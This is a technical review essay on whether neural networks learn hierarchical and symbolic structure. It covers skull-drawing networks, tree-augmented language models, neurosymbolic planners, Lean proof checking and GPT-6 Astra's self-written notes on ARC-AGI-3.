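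The experiment is less informative about gradient descent in general. The network was trained on one picture, and nothing in its task rewarded it for treating the two sides as the same. Picbreeder's visitors had selected a symmetrical pattern long before it looked like a skull, and the network kept that symmetry as it grew. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same evolutionary method, aimed at fixed target pictures without human choices, produced much more bloated networks than the originals. The fixed target may therefore be a bigger cause than gradient descent. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether a network that learned to draw thousands of skulls would discover that skulls are symmetrical.

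### Replies to the skull study

Do and colleagues found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if the architecture is right. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and trained the remaining weights from scratch, many of the hidden units became symmetrical. They also removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and continued training, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when used to reach the same size. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the representation quickly got worse with more or fewer.

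A high score on their measure shows that a network is robust, but not that it is organized by parts. They changed one weight at a time, used a vision model to check whether the picture still showed a skull, and counted the share of weights for which it did. A weight that barely affects the picture would pass this test. The images of the hidden units are better evidence, though judging them is partly subjective.

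Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on the skull study, were also involved in a reply to it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second small network that tries to compress the activity of the first one's hidden units and then reconstruct it. The first network trains on the sum

task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. A unit with a regular pattern is easier to compress, so the first network has a reason to prefer such patterns. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced units that followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much better than ordinary training did. It did not work on every run, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

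Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a task with a measurable result, division modulo 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the problems. With weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, it took a median of 98,000 steps to learn to solve the other half, compared with 8,000 with the best version of the added penalty. The researchers tuned the penalty by trial and error but used a single setting for weight decay, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. Still, the result suggests that regular representations help a network generalize, and it shows that one can push gradient descent towards them without drawing the parts by hand.

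Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence about large models. Researchers have found that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week in orderly geometric arrangements. But a 2026 study found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. The hands GPT-4o draws fit this idea, because there are far more pictures of human hands than of ape hands.

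## Does it help to build the structure in?

Marcus's remedy in 2018 was to combine deep learning with symbolic programs. If networks cannot learn hierarchical structure on their own, building it in should improve them, and researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

The most direct way to build the structure in, common in the 2010s, was to give the network the shape of the sentence's parse tree. For "cats chase mice", such a network first combines the vectors for "chase" and "mice" into a vector for the verb phrase, then combines that with the vector for "cats". In the 2020 study of question formation, only a network of this kind followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. But Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, judge tree-shaped networks too constrained to train on as much text as language models need.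 Adding a tree module to an ordinary transformer has brought more modest gains. *Forming Trees with Treeformers* (2022) reports an improvement of 1.6 percentage points on COGS, the test of translating sentences into logical formulas.

### Writing trees into the training text

A syntactic language model learns to predict a sentence together with its parse tree. It can be an ordinary transformer, because brackets in the text can spell out the tree. In October 2026 Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested the idea on a larger scale than earlier studies, which had stopped at 300 million weights. An automatic parser supplied the brackets, and the researchers compared several ways of writing each sentence:

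```
plain text                 Cats chase mice
tree                       (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)
tree, closers doubled      (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)
shuffled brackets          (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice
one pause per token        Cats · chase · mice
```

The dot stands for a pause token, a dummy symbol that carries no information. It controls for the extra computation that brackets add. Brackets make the text about 2.4 times as long for the plain tree and 3.2 times as long with doubled closers, and a transformer does a full pass through its layers for every symbol. That computation might help even if the brackets meant nothing.

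Wang and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch. Those with 500 million weights read 0.8 billion tokens of BBC News articles, and those with a billion weights read about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers tested grammar with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and with SyntaxGym, which makes similar comparisons at particular words. They also gave the largest networks 11 sets of questions on common sense, reading and school subjects. The scores, in percent, were:

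```
                         500M weights,    1B weights, web pages
                         news
                         BLiMP            BLiMP    SyntaxGym   questions
plain text               72.31            79.65    88.01       53.20
tree                     82.76            81.79    89.95       53.56
tree, closers doubled    83.72            80.98    89.00       55.88
one pause per token      70.85            80.83    86.54       55.17
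two pauses per token     72.69            80.36    86.59       55.80
```

In the news experiment, trees raised the BLiMP score by more than ten points and pause tokens did almost nothing, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. In the larger experiment, the trees' advantage on BLiMP shrank to one or two points. The network trained on trees with doubled closers did better on the questions than the plain-text network, but a network given two meaningless pause tokens did just as well.

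The size of the network may not be the reason for the change. The training text also grew more than a hundredfold and came from a different source, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between their experiments don't isolate the effect of scale. Still, the network trained on plain text, without brackets, reached 80% on BLiMP, as one would expect if enough text lets a network learn most of the structure a parser would supply. Marcus's complaint was about learning from limited data, and the trees did help when data was limited.

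The tree models also had help during testing from a parser trained on linguists' hand-drawn trees, so some of their advantage may come from the parser. To score a BLiMP sentence, the researchers added up a model's probabilities over as many as 300 trees that the parser proposed. In the question sets, the tree models read prompts that the parser had already bracketed.

Even on grammar the gains were uneven. Among the billion-weight networks, both tree models got every nested-clause item right, compared with 94.7% for the plain-text model, but the model with one pause token also got them all right. On subject-verb agreement the tree models did worse than the plain-text model, scoring 86.0% and 80.7% against 87.7%. These agreement scores are all multiples of 1/57, so the tree models probably got one and four fewer items right than the plain-text model.

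Forcing the network to use the tree worked less well than just showing it the tree. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) introduced a design in which a closing bracket can attend only to the parts of its own phrase. Later words can attend to the finished phrase but not to its parts, much as a symbolic grammar treats a noun phrase as one unit. Wang and colleagues found that this design, at 500 million weights, matched the other tree models on BLiMP but predicted ordinary text worse than the plain-text network and wrote worse summaries. Summaries often depend on a particular word inside a phrase, and in this design later words cannot attend to that word.

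The trees have to be correct. *Transformer Grammars* reports much worse results with the brackets rearranged so that "the blue", for example, became a verb phrase. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on randomly shuffled brackets, it scored 67.8% on BLiMP, compared with 70.8% for a model trained on plain text. But they tested the shuffled model on sentences without brackets, a format absent from its training data.

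### Rewarding tree-like computation

Another approach changes the training objective rather than the text. Nandi and colleagues did this with TreeReg, a training signal based on the idea of measuring how tree-like a transformer's computation is. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and Andreas, 2022) introduced such a measure, which the 2023 grokking study later used. The paper found that transformers became more tree-like during training, and that the more tree-like ones handled new combinations better.

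The idea is that the vector at the end of a phrase should have little in common with the vectors on either side of the phrase. Let h_j be the network's vector after it reads word j, scaled to length one, and let orth(x, y) be what remains of x after removing the part that points along y. Its length is 0 if the two vectors are the same and 1 if they are perpendicular. The independence of the phrase from word i to word j is

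I(i, j) = ‖orth(h_j, h_{i−1})‖ + ‖orth(h_{j+1}, h_j)‖

where any term that refers to a word outside the sentence counts as zero. Splitting a phrase after word q gets a score s(q), the independence of the left part plus that of the right part. If the parser splits the phrase after word p, the penalty is

log Σ_q e^{s(q)} − s(p)

which is small when the parser's split scores well above the others. "Cats chase mice" can split after "cats", which is correct, or after "chase":

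```
cats     chase    mice      s(after cats)   s(after chase)   penalty
(1,0)    (0,1)    (0,1)           2               0            0.13
(1,0)    (1,0)    (0,1)           1               2            1.31
```

In the first row the vectors group "chase" with "mice", and in the second they group "cats" with "chase". Gradient descent on the penalty therefore pushes the network towards the first arrangement.

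Nandi and colleagues added this penalty to ordinary next-word prediction, applying it to a quarter of the attention heads in a single layer and only once every 10 or 20 training steps. They tested it on the artificial question and tense data of 2020. Four-layer transformers trained without the penalty followed the hierarchical rule on 42% of held-out questions and 47% of tense examples, averaged over four runs. Those trained with it reached 99.6% and 90%, and on questions they learned the rule after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000.

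The gains on real English were smaller. A network trained on news text scored 80.0% on SyntaxGym with the penalty and 71.9% without it. With the penalty and only half the text, it still beat a network trained on all of the text without the penalty. It predicted new text from the same source slightly worse. In one experiment, the penalty hurt a network that learned to predict Wikipedia text while the parsed sentences came from news, raising its perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 332 to 411.

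Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (*Tree-Planted Transformers*, 2024) used trees to guide a transformer's attention weights during training. Their networks need no trees after training, and on SyntaxGym they beat both ordinary transformers and several models that generate hundreds of trees for each sentence.

Both methods produce an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts. The experiments support Marcus's view that small networks trained on limited text benefit from being given the structure, but not his view that it has to come as symbolic machinery, because a hint during training was enough. Children get no parse trees, so the results don't explain how they learn the hierarchical rule.

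### Planners, code and proof checkers

Marcus mainly wanted a hybrid with a separate symbolic program instead. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a 2026 test of such a hybrid, which used a symbolic planner, by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. Robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used far less energy.

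Building the structure in clearly helped here, on a task whose structure was known beforehand. Marcus himself points out that the system was built only for this task and that he would prefer one that works out what it needs for each new task. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a narrower addition. A symbolic component kept track of which actions were possible at each moment, so the language model did not have to infer them. Models with 4 to 27 billion weights that used this component outperformed larger models without it.

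At the opposite extreme, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the two methods work better together than either does alone, though they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

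Marcus now counts many successful products as hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, based on leaked source code. The file he calls its kernel has 3,167 lines of conventional code, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He adds that when a model calls a code interpreter, it relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the task. The interpreter is stronger evidence than the branching code. Nearly every product built on a language model contains if-then rules, so if those are enough to make a system symbolic, hardly any purely neural products exist. An interpreter can carry out nested procedures exactly, to any depth its memory allows, which a network answering in one pass cannot do.

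Proof checkers are the most striking case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He argued that the proof depended on Alpöge's guidance over several months, on Lean, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over the years. He doubts that the method will work in fields such as medicine or business, where no program can check each step.

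A checker helps a great deal even though it doesn't find any of the proof. Suppose a system proposes each step of a 100-step proof correctly 90% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the system tries again, it needs about 111 proposals to finish. But the checker is of no use if the system never proposes the right step. A proof is also hierarchical, with lemmas inside lemmas, so the system has to organize the steps as well as propose them. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean can confirm that a shorter version is valid, but the system has to find it.

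### GPT-6 Astra's notes

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Marcus responded the same day with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. (A world model is an internal description of a situation that a system can use to predict what will happen.) He called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and manipulates them. He also called robustness "THE key question", complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and described his assessment as very tentative.

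His evidence came from the organization that runs the ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that Astra wrote itself compact notes in a notation of its own. A line such as

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

records an ordered plan for two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Other notes matched each operation to the screen position of its control, or recorded the player's location and what it was carrying. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, short of a full programming language.

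Astra's scores depended on what it could keep between turns. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort and less at lower ones. When the testing software also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all effort settings, and at the highest setting it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra therefore relied on more than its visible notes, but nobody outside OpenAI can see the hidden reasoning to judge how symbolic it is.

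ARC Prize let Astra run its own code only in separate tests, where it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Marcus likewise expects trouble with open-ended tasks. He suggested trying Astra on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage bet on in 2024. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, one of these is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

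### Did the tools supply the ability, or did the network learn it?

Marcus attributes these successes to giving networks what they lack. An interpreter runs a loop exactly, Lean rejects invalid proof steps, and written notes hold variables with definite values, such as a position or a length. The software around a model also corrects its mistakes. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code contains routines that repair malformed requests to run a tool, or ask the model to try again. Anthropic would not need these routines if networks handled symbols reliably.

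The other account is that a network can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, as Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun have argued in reply to Marcus. No engineer gave Astra its notation or the rules of the games. In the tests where it could not run code, the same network wrote and read its notes, so no symbolic program processed them. Models may learn to use tools in the same way. Ronacher thinks recent Anthropic models most likely practised with Claude Code, or something very like it, during training.

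The two accounts agree that symbols are useful, so Astra's notes support Marcus's view that good reasoning needs them. They disagree about whether engineers have to add the machinery, and two comparisons would bear on that:

```
                              tools supply            network has learned
                              the ability             the ability
same network, no tools        fails even on           does well on short problems,
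                              short problems          slips on long ones
same tools, weaker network    still does well         does much worse
```

Results so far differ by task. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment, an ordinary program provided the structure by organizing the work, and small models were good enough to supply the moves. On ARC-AGI-3, a better network seems to have made most of the difference. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI as estimating that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 30% with the testing software that took Astra above 96%. That estimate is secondhand, and the software is not much of a symbolic tool because it only preserves earlier work.

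For proofs, the experiment would answer a question Marcus asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, after OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. Researchers could give one model the same theorems under both conditions. They would need to allow equal computation in each, for the same reason Wang and colleagues needed pause tokens. If the model proved nearly as much without feedback, Lean would mostly be certifying an ability the network already had.

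Researchers could also test whether Astra uses its notes. They could change a recorded position from (24,20) to (24,19) and see whether its next moves fit the altered position, as McCoy and colleagues did when they moved "clever" inside GPT-OSS. If the moves stayed the same, the notes would only describe a computation taking place elsewhere.

None of this would show where the network got the idea of symbols, since its training text is full of code and algebra that people wrote. To find out, researchers would have to train a network on text without any formal notation and then give it unfamiliar games. If it invented a notation anyway, ordinary language would be enough for a network to learn symbols. If it did not, the symbols in today's models probably came from people, through the training text rather than through machinery that engineers added.
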